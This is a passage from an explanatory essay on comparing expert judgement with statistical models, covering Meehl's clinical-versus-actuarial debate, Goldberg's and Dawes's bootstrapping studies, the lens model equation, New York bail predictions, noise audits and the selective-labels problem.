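# Comparing expert decisions with a model's to find the blind spots of both

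## What is compared and what a disagreement can mean

Researchers who study judgement often compare an expert's decisions with a statistical model's output for the same cases. The expert may be a judge, a doctor or someone who screens calls to a child-protection hotline. The model may be anything that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction or a decision, from a points table on a card to a machine-learning program. In most of the early work, researchers asked which of the two does better. The cases on which the expert and the model disagree can also reveal mistakes in the expert's habits, gaps in an institution's data, or confusion about what the decision is for.

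For example, when a patient arrives at an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, a doctor must decide whether to admit or discharge them. A standard aid, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and a few other facts to give a total between 0 and 23. Under US and international guidelines, a patient who scores 0 or 1 can safely go home. Suppose a patient scores 1 but tells the doctor that they take blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include blood thinners, and the hospital's electronic record may not list them either if the patient has seldom seen a doctor. The doctor admits the patient, even though a score of 1 indicates discharge.

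Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, used this gap in the score to motivate a study of 3,617 such patients at three hospitals. Their set-up supplies most of the terms that any comparison needs. The recorded features, X, are the facts in the data, which both the expert and the model can see. In this study, they are the nine patient characteristics behind the score. Private information, Z, is whatever the expert can see about a case that is not in the data, such as the blood thinners (Alur and colleagues call it U). The decision is what the expert does, which here is to admit or discharge the patient. The outcome, Y, is what happened later. Alur and colleagues counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

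A model's target is the quantity its makers set it to predict, which can differ both from Y and from what the expert cares about. The Glasgow-Blatchford score measures the risk that a patient will need a transfusion, need treatment to stop the bleeding, or die. Even in this fairly simple case, the target and the outcome do not quite match, because Alur and colleagues' list of bad outcomes includes readmission but not transfusion.

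Predictions also differ from decisions. A score of 5 determines whether a patient is admitted only once someone has set a threshold, and a doctor's admission of a patient is an action rather than a forecast. To compare the two, Alur and colleagues had to treat each admission as a prediction that something bad would happen. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) want analysts to keep prediction, decision and outcome separate throughout, because institutions have often installed accurate models and seen no improvement in the lives of the people concerned.

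### Four explanations of a disagreement

When the doctor admits a patient whom the score would discharge, the bare fact of the disagreement fits four quite different stories.

| Explanation | In the bleeding case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert errs, through noise or systematic error | The doctor is having a bad night, or always overrates the danger in one kind of patient | For noise: different decisions on the same or equivalent cases. For systematic error: outcomes that keep contradicting the decisions for one identifiable kind of case |
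| The model lacks information | The patient takes blood thinners | Among cases with the same X, the expert's decisions go with Y; adding the missing fact to the data improves the model |
| Expert and model serve different aims | The doctor accepts many needless admissions to avoid one missed bleed | The disagreement shrinks when analysts change the target, or the cost they attach to each kind of error |
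| The model has learned badly from its data | The points reflect patients unlike this hospital's | Predictions fail on new cases, and a refit on better data with the same X repairs them |

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same or equivalent cases. Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after the Louisiana State University football team lost unexpectedly. The effect appears only across many cases. Systematic error is a mistake that recurs in a predictable direction for an identifiable kind of case. Finding it usually requires outcomes, which often exist only for cases the expert decided one way. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. For example, nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial.

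A model's prediction can be wrong because the model lacks information or because it has learned badly, and the two are easy to confuse because the expert may well be right in both cases. Better training can correct bad learning, since the facts are already in X, but it cannot recover a decisive fact that is missing from X, which somebody has to collect. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the usual ways a model comes to learn badly. Records have gaps, for which statisticians have no very good remedy. Too many features can obscure the stable patterns. Populations also change faster than institutions update their formulas, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years.

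It is often impossible to tell from a failure rate alone whether a hospital's records held too little information or the model had learned patterns elsewhere that did not carry over. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. In an outside evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Either problem could explain these figures. Refitting the model on local records would help to determine which one does.

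A difference in aims can produce a lot of disagreement with no mistake on either side. In the bleeding study, the most accurate rule was to admit every patient with a score above 7. It was correct for about 79% of patients, and the doctors were correct for about 55%. But the errors differed in kind. Of every 1,000 patients, roughly 420 went on to have a bad outcome. The rule would have sent about 113 of those home, while the doctors sent home about four. In exchange, the doctors admitted about 440 patients who turned out not to need it, compared with about 93 under the rule. Few emergency doctors would consider a missed bleed and an unnecessary admission equally bad, but accuracy counts each as one error.

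The doctors' decisions are still open to some criticism. A more cautious rule, admitting any patient with a score above 2, would have missed about 13 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, nine more than the doctors missed, but avoided around 110 of their needless admissions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the hospital's priorities and can't be determined from the data.

Sometimes an institution has no single aim. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and Zhang (2022) of how US housing authorities rank applicants for vouchers. The priority categories mixed health needs, ties to the local community, and old ideas about who deserves help, and nobody had specified a housing outcome for the ranking to maximise. A model trained on one such outcome would often disagree with the officials, and it would be hard to call either wrong.

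The four explanations can also be true at once. The doctor in the example may know about the blood thinners but overrate their danger. The disagreement would then reflect both private information and an error in using it.

### Meehl and the contest of accuracy

For most of its history, the comparison had a narrower purpose, which was to find out whether experts or models predicted more accurately. The earliest example known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees' prospects. According to Recht's account, predictions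 of parole violation were correct 51% of the time for both the count and one psychiatrist, and 30% of the time for another psychiatrist. Predictions of success were correct 80% to 86% of the time for all three. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned such scattered results into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Given a fixed set of data about a person and a short list of possible outcomes, does a formula or a specialist combine the data into the more accurate prediction? "Clinical" here refers to any informal judgement a specialist makes in their head, in any setting. Meehl separated the kind of data from the way of combining them, since a formula can include an interviewer's impression and a specialist can use test scores in an informal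 judgement.

In an early study, Wittman (1941) predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using a scale of 30 items, many of them the psychiatrists' own interpretations of a patient's character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the result correctly for 90%, and the psychiatric staff for 52%. So the staff's observations held useful information, but the staff lost much of it when they combined them.

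In 1954 Meehl found about 20 comparisons of specialists with formulas, and Grove and Meehl later reported that the formula had equalled or beaten the specialist in every one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure, and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. According to Grove and Meehl, 64 of these studies favoured the formula by a margin of practical interest (say, 60% correct against 50%), 64 were close to a tie, and 8 favoured the human judge. The 8 had nothing obvious in common. Long experience made little or no difference to the judges' accuracy.

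Later reviews mostly point the same way. Recht reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compared 48 predictions and found that statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. The gap may be wider in hiring. According to an abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, a meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that combining the data by formula improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even when the human judges knew the job and the organisation well.

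Medicine is a partial exception. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a systematic review from 2024, covers 41 studies that directly compared doctors with models at predicting patient outcomes. The doctors did about as well as the models, and sometimes better, at discrimination, the ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias, so the review is weak evidence for overturning the older result, but it is a reason not to assume that any given published model will beat the doctors on a particular ward.

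### What a lost contest leaves open

Meehl himself raised the obvious objection and gave what is now the standard example of it. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table's forecast will stay at 90% because it has no column for broken legs. The blood thinners are a broken leg in this sense, since they should change the prediction but are not in the formula.

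Experts do not beat formulas more often even though, in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, they had all the formula's information and more. The formula did not have more information than the experts in any of the studies. Sarbin (1943) gave college counsellors test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each new student. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record predicted the women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and the men's grades better.

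Part of the answer is arithmetical. Recht groups cases with identical recorded features and asks what single prediction would score best in each group. The Brier score, a common measure, scores each prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The best prediction for a group is the group's own rate. If 20% of patients with the same recorded features have a bad outcome, nobody who must give them all the same number can do better than 20%. A formula that has estimated the rates well is therefore very hard to beat on average, almost by definition.

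But the proof assumes that every prediction depends on X alone, and private information breaks that assumption. Take a large group of patients with the same X, of whom 20% will have a bad outcome. The formula gives all of them 20% and has an average Brier score of 0.16. Three imaginary doctors see the same patients:

- Doctor A gives half of them 30% and the other half 10%, on a whim. The score worsens to 0.17.
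- Doctor B gives the same two numbers but has noticed something real: the patients at 30% do have bad outcomes 30% of the time, and the others 10%. The score improves to 0.15.
- Doctor C has noticed exactly what B noticed but exaggerates, and says 60% and 20%. The score is 0.20, the worst of all.

A and B look alike in a log of disagreements with the formula. C ranks last on accuracy, behind a doctor who was guessing. Yet C can tell apart two kinds of patient that the formula treats as identical, and replacing C's 60% with 30% and C's 20% with 10% would produce B's score. An expert can therefore be less accurate than the model on average and still know something the model leaves out, because an accuracy score combines what the expert knows with how well the expert uses it.

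Meehl's own answer to the broken-leg problem was to count how often clinicians are right when they claim to spot an exception, and to ignore them if the table still does better. He wrote in the book's last sentence that "always the actuary will have the final word." This is a sound way to decide whom to follow, but it is too blunt for finding out what the expert knows. Doctor C would fail the check, and the hospital would discard a real observation along with the exaggeration.

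The emergency doctors in the bleeding study seem to have been somewhat in C's position. They were less accurate than several simple thresholds on the score, partly because they were so determined not to miss a bleed. But Alur and colleagues found, with a formal test, that the doctors could distinguish between patients with the same nine recorded characteristics. A model trained only on those characteristics could not have captured whatever the doctors were responding to.

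Simply putting the expert and the model together may not be enough to benefit from such knowledge. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials of doctors working with language models and found that the pair did not always outperform the language model alone, though it describes the evidence as preliminary. Grove and Meehl had suggested looking at past cases in which the clinician did better than the formula, asking what data the clinician claims to have used, and trying those data in the formula. In the meantime, they suggested teaching clinicians some of the statistics from past experience.

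## Modelling the expert's own decisions to measure inconsistency

Consistency is easier to study than accuracy because it can be measured without knowing how the cases turned out. An analyst can train a model to predict the expert's decisions, then look at how far the actual decisions stray from the predictions.

### How to build a model of an expert

The simplest recipe is more than half a century old. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes it for clinical psychologists, but it would work for anyone who judges many cases from the same kinds of facts. The analyst collects a set of cases, writes each recorded feature as a number, and adds the expert's judgement of each case, also as a number. A linear regression then gives the weights that reproduce the judgements as closely as possible:

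judgement = b₁·X₁ + b₂·X₂ + … + bₖ·Xₖ + residual

The weights describe the expert's average policy by showing how far the expert's judgement usually moves when one feature changes and the others stay the same. The residual is the part of each judgement that the weights don't reproduce. To judge a new case by this policy, the analyst multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, leaving out the residual. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant, analysts usually train a model to estimate the probability of a yes. Either way, they should fit the model on some cases and test it on others, because it will partly reproduce the expert's whims in the cases it was fitted to.

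The model can outperform the expert it copies because it leaves out the residual. Suppose a doctor rates the danger to bleeding patients from 0 to 100, adding an average of 10 points for low blood pressure. After a bad night the doctor adds 25, and on a quiet morning 2. Over several hundred ratings these variations mostly cancel out, and the regression gives low blood pressure a weight of about 10. Unlike the doctor, the model applies that weight every time, which helps if 10 is roughly right.

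A regression fitted to a doctor's decisions averages out the noise in them but keeps any mistake the doctor makes every time. If the doctor always gives too little weight to age, so will the regression. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who pointed out in 1965 that when experts share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their decisions will contain it too.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea of modelling an expert's decisions to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who proposed using linear models to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. Psychologists call replacing an expert with a model of that expert "judgmental bootstrapping". *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) warns that this is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping.

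### The lens model equation

Whether dropping the residual helps depends on what is in it. It may reflect the doctor's bad night, but it may also reflect blood thinners that the doctor knew about and the record did not list. In 1964 the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker published what psychologists call the lens model equation, which separates the two. It builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea that people see the world through a lens of imperfect cues.

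The analyst needs outcomes for this step. Using the same cases and the same features, the analyst fits one regression that predicts the outcomes and another that predicts the expert's judgements. Then:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- **r_a** is the expert's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- **R_e** is the correlation between the outcomes and the regression's predictions of them. It measures how predictable the cases are from X.
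- **R_s** is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the regression's predictions of those. Researchers read it as consistency, since an expert who applied fixed weights without fail would have an R_s of 1.
- **G** is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is close to 1 when the expert's average weights resemble the right ones.
- **C** is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is positive when the expert departs from the usual policy in the cases where the outcome also departs from the formula, and in the same direction. That takes valid knowledge outside the model: either private information, or a pattern among the recorded features that a weighted sum can't express.

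The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people think. When the judgements and the outcomes are each rescaled to have a variance of 1, each splits into a predicted part, with a standard deviation of R, and a residual, with a standard deviation of √(1−R²). Regression residuals never correlate with the features that went into the regression, so the predicted part on one side can't correlate with the residual on the other. The expert's judgements can therefore correlate with the outcomes only through the predicted parts (the first term) and the residuals (the second).

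The model of the expert has no residual. Its accuracy is simply G·R_e.

Suppose an expert has sensible weights (G = 0.9), works in a field where both the outcomes and the expert are fairly predictable (R_e = R_s = 0.7), and knows a little that the model doesn't capture (C = 0.05). The first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441. The second is 0.05 × 0.714 × 0.714, or about 0.026. The expert's accuracy is therefore about 0.47, and the model's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Inconsistency lowers the expert's accuracy by 0.19, while the extra knowledge raises it by less than 0.03.

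To beat the model, the expert would need a C above about 0.37. In general the expert wins only if

C > G · R_e/√(1−R_e²) · √((1−R_s)/(1+R_s))

If the expert were more consistent, with an R_s of 0.9, the required C would fall to about 0.20. The required C also falls when cases are hard to predict from the recorded features, because a consistent policy helps less there. With R_e at 0.4 and everything else as in the first example, a C of 0.17 would be enough.

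An expert who loses to their own model may still have something to add, like the imaginary doctor who exaggerated a real difference between patients. Raising C to 0.2 gives the expert real and useful knowledge, but their accuracy rises only to 0.54, well short of the model's 0.63. If the expert keeps this knowledge but lets it move the judgement less, so that R_s rises to 0.95, their accuracy becomes 0.64, slightly above the model's.

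### Goldberg's psychologists

Goldberg tested all this on data that Paul Meehl had collected. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only the patients' scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that yields 11 scale scores. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had picked this task because psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, so a weighted sum of them ought to do badly.

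Goldberg fitted a regression to each of 29 psychologists' ratings. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to, and the other four were behind by 0.01 or less. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, 86% were still more accurate than their psychologist. Models fitted to only a tenth of the profiles were more accurate 72% of the time.

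The average gain is small because the scores predicted the diagnosis only moderately well (R_e = 0.46), the psychologists were already fairly consistent (R_s = 0.77), and their weights were only decent (G = 0.68). Their C was 0.08, and with these figures they would have needed about 0.13 to match the accuracy of their models.

In one of the seven groups, with 181 patients, the psychologists did clearly better, 0.20 to 0.13. Their average weights fit those patients poorly (G was only 0.24), but C was 0.19. They had no private information, so their advantage must have come from patterns among the scores or from luck.

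Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model of a single psychologist. Modelling the average, unlike modelling individuals, lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise and the regression mainly discarded useful knowledge. A simple formula that added and subtracted five of the scores did better than all of these methods, at 0.44, but deriving such a formula requires known diagnoses. Bootstrapping appealed to Goldberg because it works without them, as for a psychologist at a suicide-prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller.

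### Dawes changes his mind

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in 1971 in his own department's graduate admissions. In 1969 the faculty had rated 111 students who entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings. A model that predicted the committee's ratings from a test score, undergraduate grades and the quality of the student's college reached 0.25. Dawes later pointed out that the committee had kept changing its rating scale, so the 0.19 rests on only 23 students. With so few students, that correlation could easily be off by more than the gap between the two figures.

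At first Dawes explained the result much as Goldberg had, saying that experts follow valid principles badly and the model extracts those principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he quoted this explanation and added, "I was wrong." He had wondered whether the experts' weights mattered at all, and had asked an assistant to build 10,000 models with random weights for each task. Only the direction of each weight was fixed, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

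| Correlation with the true result | Experts | Models of the experts | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from MMPI scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by the Oregon committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
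| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On average the random models did about as well as the models of the experts, and in the Oregon committee's case far better. Giving every feature the same weight did better still, because the exact weights matter little once the signs are right. For example, if two features are unrelated, a rule that counts the first double and a rule that counts the second double will produce scores that correlate at 0.80.

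The random models undermine only half of the original explanation, the claim that experts carry a wise policy in their heads. They also make a high G less impressive, because nearly anyone who knows which way each feature points will get one. But the experts are still less accurate than their own models in every row of the table. Their departures from their average policy made them less accurate, whether or not the policy was anything special. Dawes thought the experts did contribute knowledge of which facts to look at and which way each one points.

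Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, given five financial ratios for each. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and refitted the models, after which 72% of the models beat their officer. The officers' predictions were the same in both analyses, so a single comparison of this kind deserves some suspicion until the analyst has tried other reasonable ways of coding the features.

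### What the pooled studies show

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version of 2008 covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks. The average accuracy of the people was 0.55, and the average accuracy of the models of them, G·R_e, was 0.64. Mean R_s was 0.80, mean G was 0.81, and mean C was only 0.05. Whichever way Karelaia and Hogarth divided up the tasks, the models were more accurate on average than the people.

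The mean C probably understates the value for experts at work. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with two or three cues that the experimenter supplied, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero when a paper on an experiment gave no value for C. C was 0.03 where experimenters supplied the facts and 0.13 where people had to find or assess them, which suggests that those people picked up things the investigators had not recorded. It was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. The experts' figure reflects substantial extra knowledge, but it is still below the threshold, which would be around 0.23 with the experts' average values for the other terms.

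After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their policies more consistently than novices but did not have better policies, and the gain in consistency was too small to make them noticeably more accurate.

Kaufmann and Wittmann left out every study in which people received feedback or had a chance to learn, on the grounds that professionals seldom get either. The models still did better overall, but the humans did better in some individual studies. General practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant came closer to a guideline expert's decisions than their models did, by 0.05. Managers of life-insurance agencies predicted which salesmen would succeed better than their models did, by 0.08, and polygraph examiners outperformed theirs by 0.06. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the models' advantage depended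 on the field or on expertise, so it would be hard to predict where the next exception will occur.

### The predicted judge in New York

Most of these studies are small, and the people in them were judging files for a researcher. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to real decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't appear in court. Besides a model of the defendants' behaviour, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model, which they call the predicted judge, to predict whether the judge would jail a defendant, given the criminal record, the current charge and other recorded features.

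The logic is Goldberg's, with more emphasis on private information. A real judge sees X and also Z, such as the defendant's demeanour. The predicted judge's decisions are the real judge's decisions averaged over Z. If judges use Z well, they should outperform the predicted judge, which uses only X.

Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so the groups had similar defendants. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more of its defendants than the most lenient group and had 9.9% less crime, which the study defines as failure to appear in court. The researchers then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those most likely to be jailed according to a model of the judges' decisions. This achieved the same 9.9% reduction in crime with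 a 4.7-point rise in detention, and a 13.4% reduction with the full 6.6-point rise. Overall, ranking defendants this way gave roughly half the improvement that came from ranking them by predicted risk, although the model of the judges was not trained on outcomes. Judges also did worse than a model of their decisions in a separate set of 151,461 felony cases from 40 large counties.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the model might beat the judges even if every judge were perfectly consistent, because the predicted judge is an average of many judges. Goldberg had already found, with 29 psychologists, that the average of a group tends to beat its typical member. To address this, the researchers trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases and reran the simulation with each model. Every one of these models did better than the actual judges.

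This answers most of the objection, though perhaps not all of it. The single-judge models were compared with the decisions of whole groups of judges, so some of their advantage may come from applying one person's policy to every case, when the actual cases were divided among judges with different policies. That part of the advantage would still reflect noise, but noise from differences between judges rather than from any one judge's inconsistency.

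Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever moves judges away from their predicted decisions, whether mood or a defendant's appearance, adds noise, not signal. This seems right about the net effect, but it doesn't show that Z, the information only the judge sees, is worthless. A judge who correctly senses something in a defendant's manner, but lets it outweigh ten missed court dates, would also make worse decisions than the predicted judge.

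Predicting the judges' decisions also exposed a consistent pattern in how they treated high-risk defendants. The predicted chances of jail were all low and close together for low-risk defendants, but widely spread for those with the highest risk, some of whom had a low predicted chance of being jailed. These predictions depend only on recorded features, so the spread can't come from a judge's day-to-day inconsistency. Judges were regularly treating certain identifiable kinds of high-risk defendant as if they were safe, which looks like systematic error or a different idea of what bail is for.

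### Asking the same question twice

The most direct way to measure noise is to give an expert the same case twice, without telling them, and see whether their answer changes. This requires neither a model nor knowledge of the outcome.

In *Autoencoders for Strategic Decision Support*, Verboven, Berrevoets and colleagues (2020) tested the consistency of ten experts at a European human-resources services company. The experts labelled employee and employer records as normal or unusual, or said that they couldn't decide. The 49 employee records included nine duplicates, and the 40 employer records included five. The experts gave the duplicate the same label 71% of the time for employee records, which had five features each, and 60% of the time for employer records, which had eleven. For each of the fourteen duplicates, at least one expert gave the two copies different labels.

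Verboven and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random answers, and consider the experts barely better than that. But the right benchmark is uncertain. Someone labelling at random would match their own earlier label 68% of the time if they labelled 80% of records "normal", but only 33% of the time if they used all three labels equally. The samples are also small (64 matches out of 90, and 30 out of 50). The researchers deliberately included records on which their outlier-detection programs disagreed, so the cases were probably harder than the experts' usual work. The study is good evidence that these experts wavered a lot on difficult records, but it doesn't measure how much they waver in their jobs.

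*When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* cites findings that doctors, too, often disagree with their own first diagnosis when they review a case a second time.

Repeating cases only measures how much one expert's own decisions vary. Companies and courts also need to know how much their experts differ from each other, since a client or defendant usually gets whichever one is free. In a noise audit, several experts independently judge the same set of realistic cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their 2021 book *Noise*. Executives wrote up typical cases for the company's underwriters, who set the prices of policies. For every pair of underwriters who had priced the same case, the auditors divided the difference between the two prices by their average. The median result was 55%, which is roughly the difference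 between one underwriter asking $8,000 for a policy and another asking $14,000. Most of the executives had expected about 10%.

This is a problem whatever the correct premium is. If it is $8,000, a quote of $14,000 will lose the customer, and if it is $14,000, a quote of $8,000 means selling the insurance at a large loss. But the audit doesn't show which underwriter to copy.

The 55% combines three kinds of variation. Some underwriters charge more than others across the board. Some are strict about one kind of risk and relaxed about another, and might be perfectly steady in both. Only the rest is the inconsistency that duplicate cases can reveal. A company's next step depends on which kind it has, because a shared pricing guide could bring steady but different underwriters into line and would do less for someone whose prices depend on the time of day. A model of a single underwriter would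 miss the first two kinds entirely, since an underwriter can have an R_s of 1 and still charge twice as much as everyone else.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat noise as a fault wherever it appears, and recommend algorithms as one remedy. However, *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* notes that others have criticised the claim that algorithms remove unwanted noise, and that a small amount of noise has improved performance in some collaboration games.

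### Unpredictable decisions can be consistent

Researchers call R_s consistency, but it measures how well a weighted sum of recorded features predicts the expert's decisions. Noise lowers it, but so does consistently using facts that aren't in the data, or following a fixed rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as ignoring a patient's age unless the blood pressure is low. An expert who changed policy for good reasons halfway through the records will also seem erratic when one model is fitted to the whole period.

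A judge who releases every defendant whose employer comes to court to vouch for them, and nobody else, is perfectly consistent. But if the court doesn't record which employers came, the decisions will look close to random to anyone modelling them from its records.

Repeated cases can help separate an expert's inconsistency from responses to things the model leaves out. Suppose a doctor's R_s is 0.7. The recorded features then account for about half of the variation in the doctor's ratings (0.7² = 0.49), leaving 51% unexplained. Now the doctor rates the same patients again, without recognising them. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.9, only about 10% of the variation is noise, and the other 41% is a stable response to something the model doesn't include. If they correlate at 0.55, about 45% is noise and only about 6% is a stable response of this kind. According to Goldberg, a decade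 of research on clinical judgement had mostly found the second pattern: simple regressions predicted experts' judgements about as well as the experts' own repeated judgements did. But those experts usually worked from a short list of scores and had little else to respond to.

Few institutions can run this test on the decisions they care about most. A hospital can slip an old scan back into a radiologist's pile, but a court can't repeat a bail hearing with the same defendant and a judge who has forgotten the first one. Giving the judge a written summary instead would leave out the very details in question. Researchers who study judges therefore often have only the part of past decisions that a model can't explain. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* treats that part as a pool of all the influences that a statistician can't observe, and examines how far it reveals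 judges who care little about the facts of the case. In an asylum hearing, though, the facts include how the applicant answered questions about the journey and whether the story was consistent. If nobody recorded that in a form the model could use, a judge who paid close attention to it might look as unpredictable as one who paid no attention to anything.

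## Testing experts against outcomes that are known for only some cases

A judge whose decisions look random from the court's records may be responding to something real. We could test this by checking what the defendants did afterward, but bail records allow this only for defendants the judge released, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date.

This is the problem of selective labels, where "label" is the machine-learning term for a case's outcome. As *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains, the experts' own past choices determine which outcomes exist, so the cases with outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. In the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, judges released 73.6% of the 758,027 defendants, so roughly 200,000 have no outcome. Of those released, 15.2% failed to appear in court, which is nearly always what "crime" means in the study's New York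 results.

The same gap exists wherever the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have worked. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that much of the older research on experts and formulas ignored this problem, for example by looking only at people who got the job. Dawes's study of graduate admissions also had this problem, since the faculty could rate only students who had entered the department.

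### Filling the gap with similar defendants

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes by giving each jailed defendant the outcome of released defendants who look the same in the data. It works if the judge chose between such defendants arbitrarily, but it can fail badly if the judge had a good reason.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with gang tattoos. Suppose judges can see a tattoo that the records don't mention, know that it strongly predicts trouble, and never release a young defendant who has one. None of the young defendants they release will have a tattoo, so imputation will assign the tattooed ones in jail the same low risk as those released.

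This error can be large. In an invented example, 20 of 100 young defendants with identical records have the tattoo, and 14 of those 20 would miss court if released. Only 8 of the other 80 would. The judges jail the 20 with the tattoo, and 10% of the defendants they release miss court. An analyst who applies that rate to the 20 in jail will expect only 2 of them to miss court. The analyst will then report that a model that releases all 100 would cause 10 missed court dates, when it would really cause 22. The analysis makes the detentions look almost pointless, even though the judges are using their private information very well.

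The bias goes the other way if judges use private information badly. If they jail people for scruffy clothes, and scruffy defendants are a bit more reliable than others with the same record, imputation will exaggerate the risk of releasing the people they jailed. So an analyst who wants to use imputation to measure how well judges decide must already know how well they use what they see.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data contain everything the expert saw. These corrections usually give extra weight to the released defendants who most resemble the jailed ones, but if judges jail everyone with a certain kind of record, there are no released defendants with that record to weight. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions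 to add to the data. This may help train a model, but it is risky for testing the experts, because a mistake that all the judges share could enter the data as fact.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of the problem by having their main comparison simulate only additional detentions. Simulating the detention of someone whom a judge released is easy, because the data show what that person did and jail would have prevented any missed court date. Only simulated releases require guessing what the defendant would have done.

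The researchers first trained a model on released defendants to predict, from age, current charge and criminal record, whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small yes-or-no flowcharts, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then used it to score new defendants.

For the riskiest 1% of these defendants, the predicted chance of failing to appear averaged 62.6%. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. That is slightly below the prediction, so the judges may have picked out slightly safer people, or the model may overestimate risk at the extreme. But most of those released did miss court, so it is hard to argue that the judges had recognised them as safe.

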